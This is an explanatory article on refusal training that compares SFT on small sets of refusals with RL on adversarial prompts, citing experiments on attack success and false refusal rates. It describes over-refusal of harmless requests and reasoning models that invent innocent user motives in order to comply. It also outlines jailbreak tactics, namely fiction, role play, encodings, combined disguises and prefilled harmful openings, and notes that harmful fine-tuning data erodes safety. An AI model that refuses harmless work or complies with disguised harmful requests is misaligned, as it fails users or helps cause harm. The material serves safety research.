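# Training language models to handle harmful requests: reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts compared with fixed sets of example refusals

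## Two ways to teach a model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a crime, while still answering ordinary questions. Developers have two main ways of doing it. They can use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), collecting example requests, pairing each with a good refusal, and training the model to copy the refusals. They can also use reinforcement learning (RL), giving the model adversarial prompts, letting it write its own answers, and rewarding the ones that handle the request safely. Adversarial prompts are requests worded to make a safety-trained model answer wrongly. Few developers use only one method. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that modern models trained on human preferences always go through SFT first and then some mixture of other methods.

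### From text predictor to assistant

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until those probabilities fit a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions, about Germany and then Italy.

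Post-training, which includes both SFT and RL, turns the text predictor into an assistant after pretraining. It has usually taken less computing time than pretraining. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 graphics-processor hours on RL for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining, though the share used for post-training is growing fast.

Language models have to be trained to refuse harmful requests, because pretraining doesn't teach them to. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training for helpfulness alone can make a model less safe, because a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful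 instructions better. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested several popular open models of the time and found them highly unsafe for this reason.

### Copying given answers

A demonstration is a prompt together with a written answer for the model to copy. When developers settle the whole collection before training starts, they have a static demonstration set. SFT then raises the probability of the demonstrated answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, define the loss, the quantity that training drives down, in a way that amounts to this:

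$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)}\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, which assigns probabilities to text. The prompt is $x$, and the demonstrated answer is $y$, which has $n$ tokens; $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's earlier tokens. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the prompt-and-answer pairs in the dataset $D$. Since $\log(1/p)$ equals $-\log p$, the sum is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated answer. For refusal training, $D$ contains both ordinary instructions paired with answers and harmful prompts paired with refusals.

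Because the loss uses a logarithm, training pushes hardest on the tokens of the example refusal to which the model gives the lowest probability. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gives it 0.01.

Every token in this formula follows the correct tokens before it, since $y_{<t}$ comes from the demonstration and never from the model. This is called teacher forcing. *RLSR* (2025), a comparison of SFT and RL on instruction following, counts it among SFT's limits because the model never explores answers of its own. The loss also contains no bad answers, so it doesn't mark a reply full of theft instructions as worse than a reply about gardening. It lowers the probability of both only by raising the probability of the demonstrated refusal.

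### Rewarding the model's own answers

RL needs no written answers. Developers supply prompts, the model writes an answer to each, and a scoring function returns a number, the reward. Training then pushes the following quantity up:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

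$D$ now contains only prompts. The model being trained generates each answer itself, written $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, which is called on-policy sampling. The reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training, usually just after SFT. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

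KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL penalty is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely writes. If the starting model writes an answer once in a thousand tries and the trained model writes it once in ten, the ratio of the two probabilities is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty effectively lowers that answer's reward by about 0.46.

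The penalty is there because the reward only approximates what the developers want. Lambert describes models that learned to repeat rare tokens because the scoring model happened to rate them highly. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token to limit this kind of behavior.

Lambert also derives which model would maximise $J$ exactly:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

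The best model's probabilities are the starting model's, each multiplied by a factor that rises steeply with the reward, then rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time, and a refusal earns 1 while compliance earns 0. The best model then refuses 45% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.5, and 94% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.2. But if the starting model never refuses, no reward helps, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Real models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but an answer that turns up once in a million samples will probably never come up in training. SFT avoids this problem because it trains the model on a refusal whether or not the model would have written it, which is one good reason to run SFT first.

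InstructGPT was trained with SFT and then RL. Contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The RL stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The researchers updated the model's parameters with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). A later algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each answer against others to the same prompt.

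The same project illustrates that neither the SFT loss nor the RL objective contains anything about safety, which enters only through the demonstrations somebody writes or the reward somebody designs. When a request was potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, and put harmlessness and truthfulness first only in the final evaluation.

### Three requests about wallets

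Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to steal wallets on a crowded train. This is the plain request. A second user makes the disguised request, which asks for the same instructions within a frame, such as a piece of fiction, so that the wording no longer looks like a request for help with theft. A third user is about to travel and asks how to avoid pickpockets. This is a harmless look-alike, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or topic.

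Safe handling means refusing or redirecting harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Neither the plain nor the disguised request should get usable instructions for theft. The model can refuse flatly, or it can explain why it won't help and offer advice on keeping a bag secure. The traveller should get a proper answer, which has to describe some of what pickpockets do.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* addresses that awkward overlap in a very similar case. In its example, the ideal response to someone who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting is "I can't help with that," but a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get a list of them. OpenAI concedes that a thief could misuse advice on deterrence, but treats this as misuse by a person, for its usage policies to deal with, rather than as misbehaviour by the model.

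Training models to handle harmful requests used to aim for nearly nothing but refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of post-training work that tries to make models offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which covers the training of OpenAI's GPT-5, goes further and describes an approach that judges the safety of the output instead of guessing the intent behind the request. "Teaching a model to refuse" is therefore now a slightly too narrow name for the subject, although most of the experiments still count refusals.

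Testers usually measure safe handling with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is better. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. Suppose a model gives usable theft instructions for 2 of 100 plain requests and 30 of 100 disguised ones, and refuses 20 of 100 harmless requests. Its ASR is 2% on the plain requests, 30% on the disguised ones and 16% on the two together, so the combined ASR depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the test. Its false refusal rate is 20%. The two rates should be read together because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0% but is useless.

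Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, a problem researchers call false refusal, over-refusal or exaggerated safety. Lambert recounts that in 2023 chat models objected to questions about how to "kill" a process, the ordinary term for stopping a running program. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 apologised and declined to recommend harming processes. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone for such cases, since the developers' data guidelines and the standing instructions given to deployed models also played a part.

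### Early history

Example refusals and RL on adversarial prompts did not develop in a neat sequence, with the second replacing the first. In early 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used one language model to red-team another, which means deliberately probing it for failures. The attacker wrote half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. After RL training with the weakest KL penalty, the attacker's questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it was repeating one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacker and target jointly, but left that to future work.

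The same year, Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack its chatbots. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 workers, who held open-ended conversations with a chatbot and rated their own success from 0 to 4. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a scoring model, whose scores served as the reward for RL. Models trained with RL became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend. A model that wrote sixteen answers and kept the one with the best score was the hardest to attack at every size, but it tended to stay harmless by being evasive, an early form of the false refusal problem. The attacks were also limited in variety, since roughly 50 of the workers produced about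 80% of them.

RL used human adversarial data before small refusal sets, a cheaper alternative, became a popular subject of study. In one well-known case, the small set came from the same data. Bianchi and colleagues drew 2,000 questions from the Anthropic collection, had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals, and added between 100 and 2,000 of these demonstrations to 20,000 ordinary ones. A few hundred made the models much safer, but too many caused false refusals. Because the dataset is fixed, its questions cannot adapt to a model's replies as the crowdworkers could from one turn to the next.

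### Three changes at once

A developer who moves from a fixed set of example refusals to RL on adversarial prompts changes three things at once. The prompts become more varied. A basic refusal set consists largely of plain requests like the one about wallets, while newer collections add disguised requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model is rewarded for answers it generates itself, instead of learning to copy given ones. The attacks may also start to adapt, if the prompts come from an attacker that adjusts to the model's defences.

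None of these requires the others. A developer can write demonstrations for disguised requests and pickpocket questions and train on them with plain SFT. RL also works on a fixed list of prompts. People who write refusals by hand can use the attacks that a learning attacker finds.

Published results often combine the three changes, though. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use RL to train a single model to play both attacker and defender, on both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. They report ASR reductions of up to 95% in models already trained with RL from human feedback, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effects of the wider prompts, the reward and the adapting attacker. Their comparison with a defender trained only on static attack data comes closer to isolating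 the attacker's effect. Measuring the effect of any one change requires an experiment that varies it and holds the other two fixed.

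## What a few hundred example refusals achieve

All three changes start from a fixed set of example refusals. A good set of a few hundred can reduce compliance with plainly worded harmful requests to a few percent, with almost no loss in the model's other abilities. The drawback is that the model also refuses more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Building the set

A developer first has to decide what the model should refuse. They can work from a written policy or sample requests that people have already tried. STAR-1, a set of 1,000 demonstrations that Yong and Bach (2025) used in *Self-Jailbreaking*, ties each example to the usage policies of leading AI companies. Bianchi and colleagues instead sampled attacks that crowdworkers had written for Anthropic. They didn't label the requests by type of harm, so they couldn't tell whether their models stayed weaker on some types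 than on others.

Example refusals have to be chosen carefully. Anthropic's collection came with chatbot replies, but Bianchi and colleagues couldn't use them as demonstrations because many weren't refusals. They also examined a chat model whose training data included a related Anthropic collection. It often replied that it didn't understand the question instead of refusing, and such replies are common in that collection. They therefore used GPT-3.5-turbo's responses and reviewed them by hand.

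Next, the developer mixes the demonstrations into a larger set of ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals could lower its loss by refusing everything. The last step is SFT, often with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. Bianchi and colleagues needed only two graphics cards for this step.

### Why so few examples can be enough

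The best argument for small sets is that models have already learned most of what they need during pretraining. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained base models on answers alone, without the prompts. This replaces $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ with $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ in the SFT loss, so the model learns what answers look like but not which request each one belongs to.

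For the safety test, An and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included refusals explaining the rule behind them. These models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests paired with responses. The first group must have learned to recognise unsafe requests during pretraining, since their fine-tuning data contained none.

Bianchi and colleagues similarly found that a model trained without any safety data gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but complied when told to argue for the claim.

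Refusing may also require only a small change in what the model writes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared a safety-trained Qwen model with its base version and identified the 50 tokens that the safety-trained model favoured most when answering harmful requests, including "I", "cannot" and "provide". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model cut its ASR on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful test requests, from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of random tokens instead gave an ASR of 35%. The researchers tested this only on harmful prompts, though, and a model pushed that hard toward "I cannot" might well refuse harmless ones too.

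On this view, the model can already identify a request for help with stealing wallets as harmful, and SFT on a refusal set only has to teach it to refuse requests it identifies as harmful.

### The 2023 experiment and a later repeat

Bianchi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Without safety data, their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Adding 100 safety demonstrations to the 20,000 ordinary ones lowered the harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the mix, lowered them substantially. Scores on three standard tests of reading and common sense changed by less than one percentage point.

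The warning about excess came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 prompts from an early version, and the model trained with 2,000 safety demonstrations responded overcautiously to more than half. They suspected that the training set contained too few prompts of this kind with proper answers.

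Even small differences in wording affected how often the models complied. Bianchi and colleagues converted their harmful questions into instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions, although the underlying requests were the same. This was an early sign that what the models learned was tied too closely to the wording of the examples. The test requests were also all direct, and the researchers expected expert attackers to get past their models.

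Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe in 2026 on newer models, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted more than 75%. All three also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Both refusal rates rose during training. For a while, the smallest model gave refusals a probability of about 10% even on an ordinary question about hurricanes.

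Their explanation concerns how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. In simplified form, let $f_\theta(x)$ be a score for how strongly a model with parameters $\theta$ leans toward refusing prompt $x$. A training step of size $\eta$ on a harmful prompt $x$ moves the parameters in the direction that raises this score fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$. The score for some other prompt $x'$ then changes by roughly

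$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$$

The product on the right is large when the same parameters control refusal for both prompts, and zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. Lu and colleagues estimated a fuller version of this product for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes was high from the start and hardly changed during SFT. Training on (harmful prompt, refusal) pairs therefore keeps making the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

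### Set size and the form of the answer

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, asked whether the answers in the set also contribute to the problem. They took harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and had a larger model rewrite each answer in different forms. For the request about stealing wallets, a bare refusal would be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A reason on its own would be something like "Stealing wallets is illegal and harms the people who lose them." The third form gives the refusal and then the reason, as most answers in the original dataset did.

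Kim and Kim then fine-tuned four base models on each version, using 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first number in each cell is the percentage of direct harmful requests from the AdvBench test set that the model complied with, and the second is the percentage of XSTest look-alikes that it answered properly.

| Safety examples | Bare refusal | Refusal, then reason | Reason only |
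|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 / 48 | 2 / 39 | 2 / 71 |
| 512 | 0 / 32 | 1 / 37 | 2 / 75 |
| 1,024 | 1 / 24 | 0 / 36 | 3 / 71 |
| 2,048 | 1 / 16 | 0 / 35 | 2 / 70 |

Training on 256 bare refusals reduced harmful compliance to 3%, so adding about 1,800 more could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. As those examples were added, false refusals on XSTest rose from 52% to 84%, far too large an increase for so small a gain.

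The decline was less steep on the other three models. Proper answers to look-alikes fell from 56% to 41% on Mistral-7B, from 50% to 40% on Gemma-2-9B and from 31% to 20% on Qwen2.5-7B. When a reason followed the refusal, set size made little difference on Llama, because most of the damage had already occurred with 256 examples.

This is surprising given the 2023 result, where false refusals became a serious problem only with much larger sets. The share of safety examples in the training data probably explains some of the difference. In their main experiment, Kim and Kim combined 256 safety examples with only 1,024 ordinary ones, so safety examples made up a fifth of the training data. Bianchi and colleagues' largest safety set made up about 9% of theirs. A count like "500 examples" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much ordinary data was used with it.

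Kim and Kim also used a strict definition of refusal. Their judge model marked a reply to a look-alike as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical caution, even when the requested information followed. The judge's labels agreed well with those of human raters who applied the same criteria, but a more lenient definition would give fewer false refusals.

At every set size, models trained on reasons alone handled look-alikes much better than models trained on bare refusals. They were slightly less safe, though the size of the difference varied. On MaliciousInstruct, a second set of direct harmful requests, the Llama model with 256 examples complied with 6% after training on reasons and 2% after training on bare refusals. With reasons, Mistral and Gemma complied with 12% and 11% at 512 examples, but only 4% each at 2,048. Qwen's rate of proper answers to look-alikes still fell as the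 set grew, from 65% to 54%, even with reasons.

### Why the opening words do the damage

Stock refusals might be harmful because a model can reach a low SFT loss on them without learning what makes a request harmful. If every safety answer opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't", almost all the model has to learn is when to produce those first tokens, since the rest follows nearly automatically. It can use any cue that separates the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones, including a word like "kill" or "steal". If the refusal instead gives a reason that mentions wallets or theft, the model can predict those words well only by using what the request was about.

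Several of Kim and Kim's experiments support this account. Moving the refusal from the beginning of the answer to the end raised the share of XSTest's harmless look-alike prompts that Llama answered properly from 39% to 60%. Replacing the stock sentence with 15 different phrasings raised it from 39% to 55%.

When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation of why something is dangerous or wrong, proper answers fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase is not a refusal, but such an explanation always followed it in training, so a model that opens with it is more likely to continue with one. One model trained this way thanked the user for asking how to fix a cracked pipe and then recommended a plumber.

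The researchers also checked which words in a prompt the models relied on. They blanked out one token at a time and measured the change in the model's uncertainty about its first output token. For the model trained on refusals with reasons, the most influential part of the prompt was a risky-sounding word in 61% of the XSTest prompts they inspected and a meaningful part of the request in 9%. For the model trained on reasons alone, the most influential part was a meaningful part of the request in 99% of prompts.

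A further test used five risky words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. Each time, the model answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. With "shoot", proper answers fell from 88% to 72%. The refusals also affected questions about other words. Proper answers to the money questions fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were attached to "money", and to 42% when they were attached to one of the other four words.

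The advantage of reasons isn't due to their length. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, making the answers about as long as the bare refusals, Llama still answered 74% of the look-alikes. Using a bigger model didn't help much either. Llama-3.1-70B answered 38% of them after training on bare refusals and 75% after training on reasons.

A more specific explanation did help. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of the look-alikes when the explanation named the requested action, compared with 66% when it called the action "such a request". With the specific wording, the model also complied with slightly more harmful requests, 4% on AdvBench and 5% on MaliciousInstruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version Meta released for general use, performed similarly. It answered 85% of the look-alikes and complied with 7% of the harmful requests on AdvBench and 4% on MaliciousInstruct.

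These results are all for plain requests. Four tests include disguised or otherwise adversarial prompts, which the safety examples didn't cover. On those tests, the Llama models trained with 256 safety examples complied with an average of 20% to 25% of the prompts, and the form of answer in the examples made little difference.

### When the training data also contains harmful examples

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful examples, by accident or on purpose. Wang and colleagues measured how much damage such examples do. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests well, on 4,500 maths problems and 500 harmful examples.

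The model's attack success rate (ASR) rose with fine-tuning from 0.3% to 81% on StrongREJECT, from 3% to 51% on JailbreakBench and from 9.5% to 87% on HarmBench. These are three sets of harmful test prompts, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the responses. The harmful examples in the training data caused the increase. When the researchers trained a Qwen model to sort news articles by topic, its ASR on StrongREJECT stayed below 2% with clean data but reached 73% when 5% of the examples were harmful.

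SFT trains a model to imitate refusals and compliant answers in the same way. How well added refusals work as a defence therefore depends on how many examples there are of each kind and which test prompts they resemble. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), the harmfulness score of a model protected by added safety examples rose from 1.0 to 53.7 as the harmful share of the customer's data grew. Filtering out the harmful examples before training kept the score at about 1.

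*DataRx* (2026) reports that randomly chosen safety data gave very inconsistent protection across Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. It concludes that choosing the right examples matters more than simply adding some.

### Restoring safety after reasoning training

Small sets of example refusals do better when they only have to repair a side effect of other training. Training a model to reason through maths or code problems can make it far less safe, even if the data contains nothing harmful. Yong and Bach compared several open reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that the attack success rate on StrongREJECT was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning versions.

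The reasoning models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. But when responding to the requests, their written reasoning often included an innocent motive that the user had never mentioned, such as testing a shop's security, and they then helped.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out a weakness in comparing released models, which can differ in training data, size, objectives and the settings used to run them. Yong and Bach's repair experiment avoids most of these differences. They repeated the training that had produced one of the unsafe models, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using 1,000 science and maths problems, but mixed in safety demonstrations from STAR-1. Each demonstration contained reasoning about the request as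 well as a final answer.

Fifty example refusals cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%, and performance on the reasoning tests stayed about the same. The cut is impressive because the judge model counted even vague, general guidance as a harmful answer. For a version built on Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

This setting is about as favourable as possible for a small set of examples, because the model had already been through safety training and could still recognise harmful requests. Yong and Bach's main evaluation covered only reasoning ability and harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model refuses more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

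On WildJailbreak, a large collection of adversarial prompts, the same 50 examples cut the ASR from 90.7% to 19.7% for Qwen and from 94.1% to 24.6% for Llama. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples barely improved on this for Llama, with an ASR of 21.4% on WildJailbreak and 7.8% on StrongREJECT. The examples contained only plainly worded harmful requests, and Yong and Bach concluded that safety training needs adversarial prompts as well. Kim and Kim's results with larger sets are consistent with this. Once a model refuses direct requests, more examples of the same kind help little, and if they are bare refusals, they mostly teach it to refuse harmless questions.

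## Why example refusals miss disguised and unusual requests

A few hundred examples can't show every harmful topic in every disguise, so some requests will resemble nothing in the set. A model that had learned to recognise harm in general could still refuse most of them, but experiments suggest that example refusals often teach something narrower, which depends on particular words in the request and on the first few words of the answer.

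### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer lists 40 harmful topics, such as theft and fraud, and 35 tactics for disguising a request, such as fiction or translation. That makes 40 × 35 = 1,400 combinations of a topic and a tactic. A user can also apply two tactics at once, for instance by asking for a short story in another language. There are 595 pairs of tactics (35 × 34 ÷ 2), which makes 40 × 595 = 23,800 combinations of a topic and a pair. Even if 300 example refusals each covered a different combination, they would cover only 300 ÷ 23,800, or about 1.3%. With three tactics at a time, the share falls to about 0.1%.

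The figures 40 and 35 are invented, and the count weights every combination equally, whereas real requests cluster in some combinations. If most people who disguise a request choose fiction, a set with examples from only 1.3% of the combinations could still cover a large part of what users send.

### Estimating the unseen share

A better question is how often the next request will be of a kind that the set lacks. The Good–Turing formula estimates this from the examples themselves. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

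$$\text{unseen share}\;\approx\;\frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $n_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If 240 of 300 examples are each the only one of their kind, the formula predicts that about 80% of future requests from the same source will be of kinds that are not in the examples.

This works because an example removed from the set at random can be treated like a new request. For 240 of the 300 examples, the other 299 include none of the same kind. The removed example therefore has an 80% chance of being of a kind missing from the rest of the set, and a new request from the same source should have about the same chance of being of a kind missing from the full set.

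With only 300 examples the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the formula to facts that occur only once in training data, gives an error bound that holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$, where $M$ is the true unseen share:

$$\left|M-\frac{n_1}{N}\right|\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 300 examples and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.30, so the true share in this case is at least about 50%. With 3,000 examples, the right-hand side would be about 0.09. A single example may also be too few for a model to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to kinds that a system has seen fewer than some minimum number of times, which can only increase the estimated gap.

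The formula has two weaknesses here. It assumes that future requests come from the same source as the examples, so a set of plain requests gives no estimate for disguised ones. Its result also depends on how requests are grouped into kinds. Nearly all future requests are unseen if every new wording counts as a new kind, but very few are if all requests for help with theft count as one. The right grouping depends on which requests the model treats alike, and the formula can't be used to find that out.

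### Attackers who look for gaps

A random sample of requests understates the problem, because attackers choose their requests deliberately. If the training covers 95% of requests as ordinary users send them, a random request falls into a gap one time in 20, but an attacker who has found a gap can use it every time.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) compared plain and disguised requests on two leading models of that year, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from the companies' own safety testing. When the prompts were sent undisguised, GPT-4 gave one harmful answer and Claude gave none. Most simple disguises worked on only a fraction of the prompts, but for every prompt and each model, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded. This is less surprising given that if 28 tactics each worked 20% of the time, independently of the others,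 an attacker who tried them all would succeed at least once 99.8% of the time.

Their results also support counting tactics in combination. Three simple tactics worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of the prompts when used separately against Claude, and on 66% when used together. The separate tactics worked on at most 17 different prompts and the combination worked on 21, so for at least four prompts, only the combination worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis, that a model can withstand several tactics one at a time but fail when an attacker combines them.

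Training a model to resist one tactic didn't protect it from others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed against it, including some that worked well on GPT-4, but other tactics still worked. Claude also refused a harmless request when Wei and colleagues put it inside the same role-play frames, so the training seems to have taught it to refuse the role-play framing itself as well as harmful requests.

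### What a concept of harm would change

A model that had learned what harm is wouldn't need an example of every combination of harmful topic and phrasing. Similarly, a person who understands why they shouldn't help a thief doesn't need to be taught separately to refuse when the thief asks in a poem.

Models do generalise in this way to some extent. After training on a few hundred refusals of plain requests, they refuse most plain requests, including ones they have never seen, so their failure rates are lower than the low coverage figures would imply. But the same models do much worse on disguised requests, which suggests that whatever they rely on to refuse plain ones is often missing or overridden when the request takes another form.

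### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons. The first is competing objectives, where a request puts the model's safety training in conflict with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. For example, a user might set rules for the answer's format that leave little room for an ordinary refusal. Developers reward models for following harmless-looking rules, and once an answer has begun cooperatively, an abrupt refusal is an unlikely continuation.

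They tested this by changing the restrictions while keeping the harmful request the same. One set of restrictions led GPT-4 to give harmful answers on 25% of the prompts, while the opposite restrictions led to none. The pressure to obey those particular restrictions, not just the extra text, must have caused the failures.

Mismatched generalisation is closer to the coverage argument. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse, such as a simple encoding. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. A more capable model can therefore have gaps that a weaker one lacks, and the count of 35 tactics above would grow as models improve.

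More varied examples should help with mismatched generalisation, at least for the forms they include. They are less likely to fix the problem of competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues trace to the training objective. For instance, the KL penalty in RL keeps the model close to its earlier version even where safety would require a large change. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they had no access to the companies' training data or the models' internals.

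### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the base version of the model, which had no safety training, and started its answers with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%.

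A base model can already complete a refusal once it has the first few words, so safety training can achieve most of its apparent effect by making those words likely. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. To check for it in released chat models, they used KL divergence to compare the chat and base models' probabilities for each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied a growing number of opening tokens from a harmful answer, the chat models' attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

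Disguises work partly because they change how an answer would naturally begin. A request for fiction invites an answer that opens like a story, and a request for a table invites one that opens with column headings. If the model's safety depends on opening with "I cannot", any request that makes another opening more natural weakens it, even if the user never mentions refusals.

Neither SFT nor RL automatically prevents the shortcut. SFT demonstrations don't include answers that begin to help a thief and then stop, so the model gets no practice at stopping. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the cooperative opening that would be penalized.

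Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why SFT concentrates on the opening even though its loss includes every token of the refusal. SFT pushes hardest on the tokens that the model finds unlikely. If the demonstrated token has probability $p_y$, and $z_y$ is the score from which the model computes that probability, the token's contribution to the loss changes with the score as follows:

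$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p_y)$$

The upward push on the score is therefore $1-p_y$. At the start of training, the base model gives "I cannot" a low probability as a reply to a request, so the push on those words is close to 1. Once those words are in place, the model already gives a high probability to a continuation like "help with that", so the push on the later words is small. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of the later probabilities is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, which shrinks to zero as the model approaches certainty.

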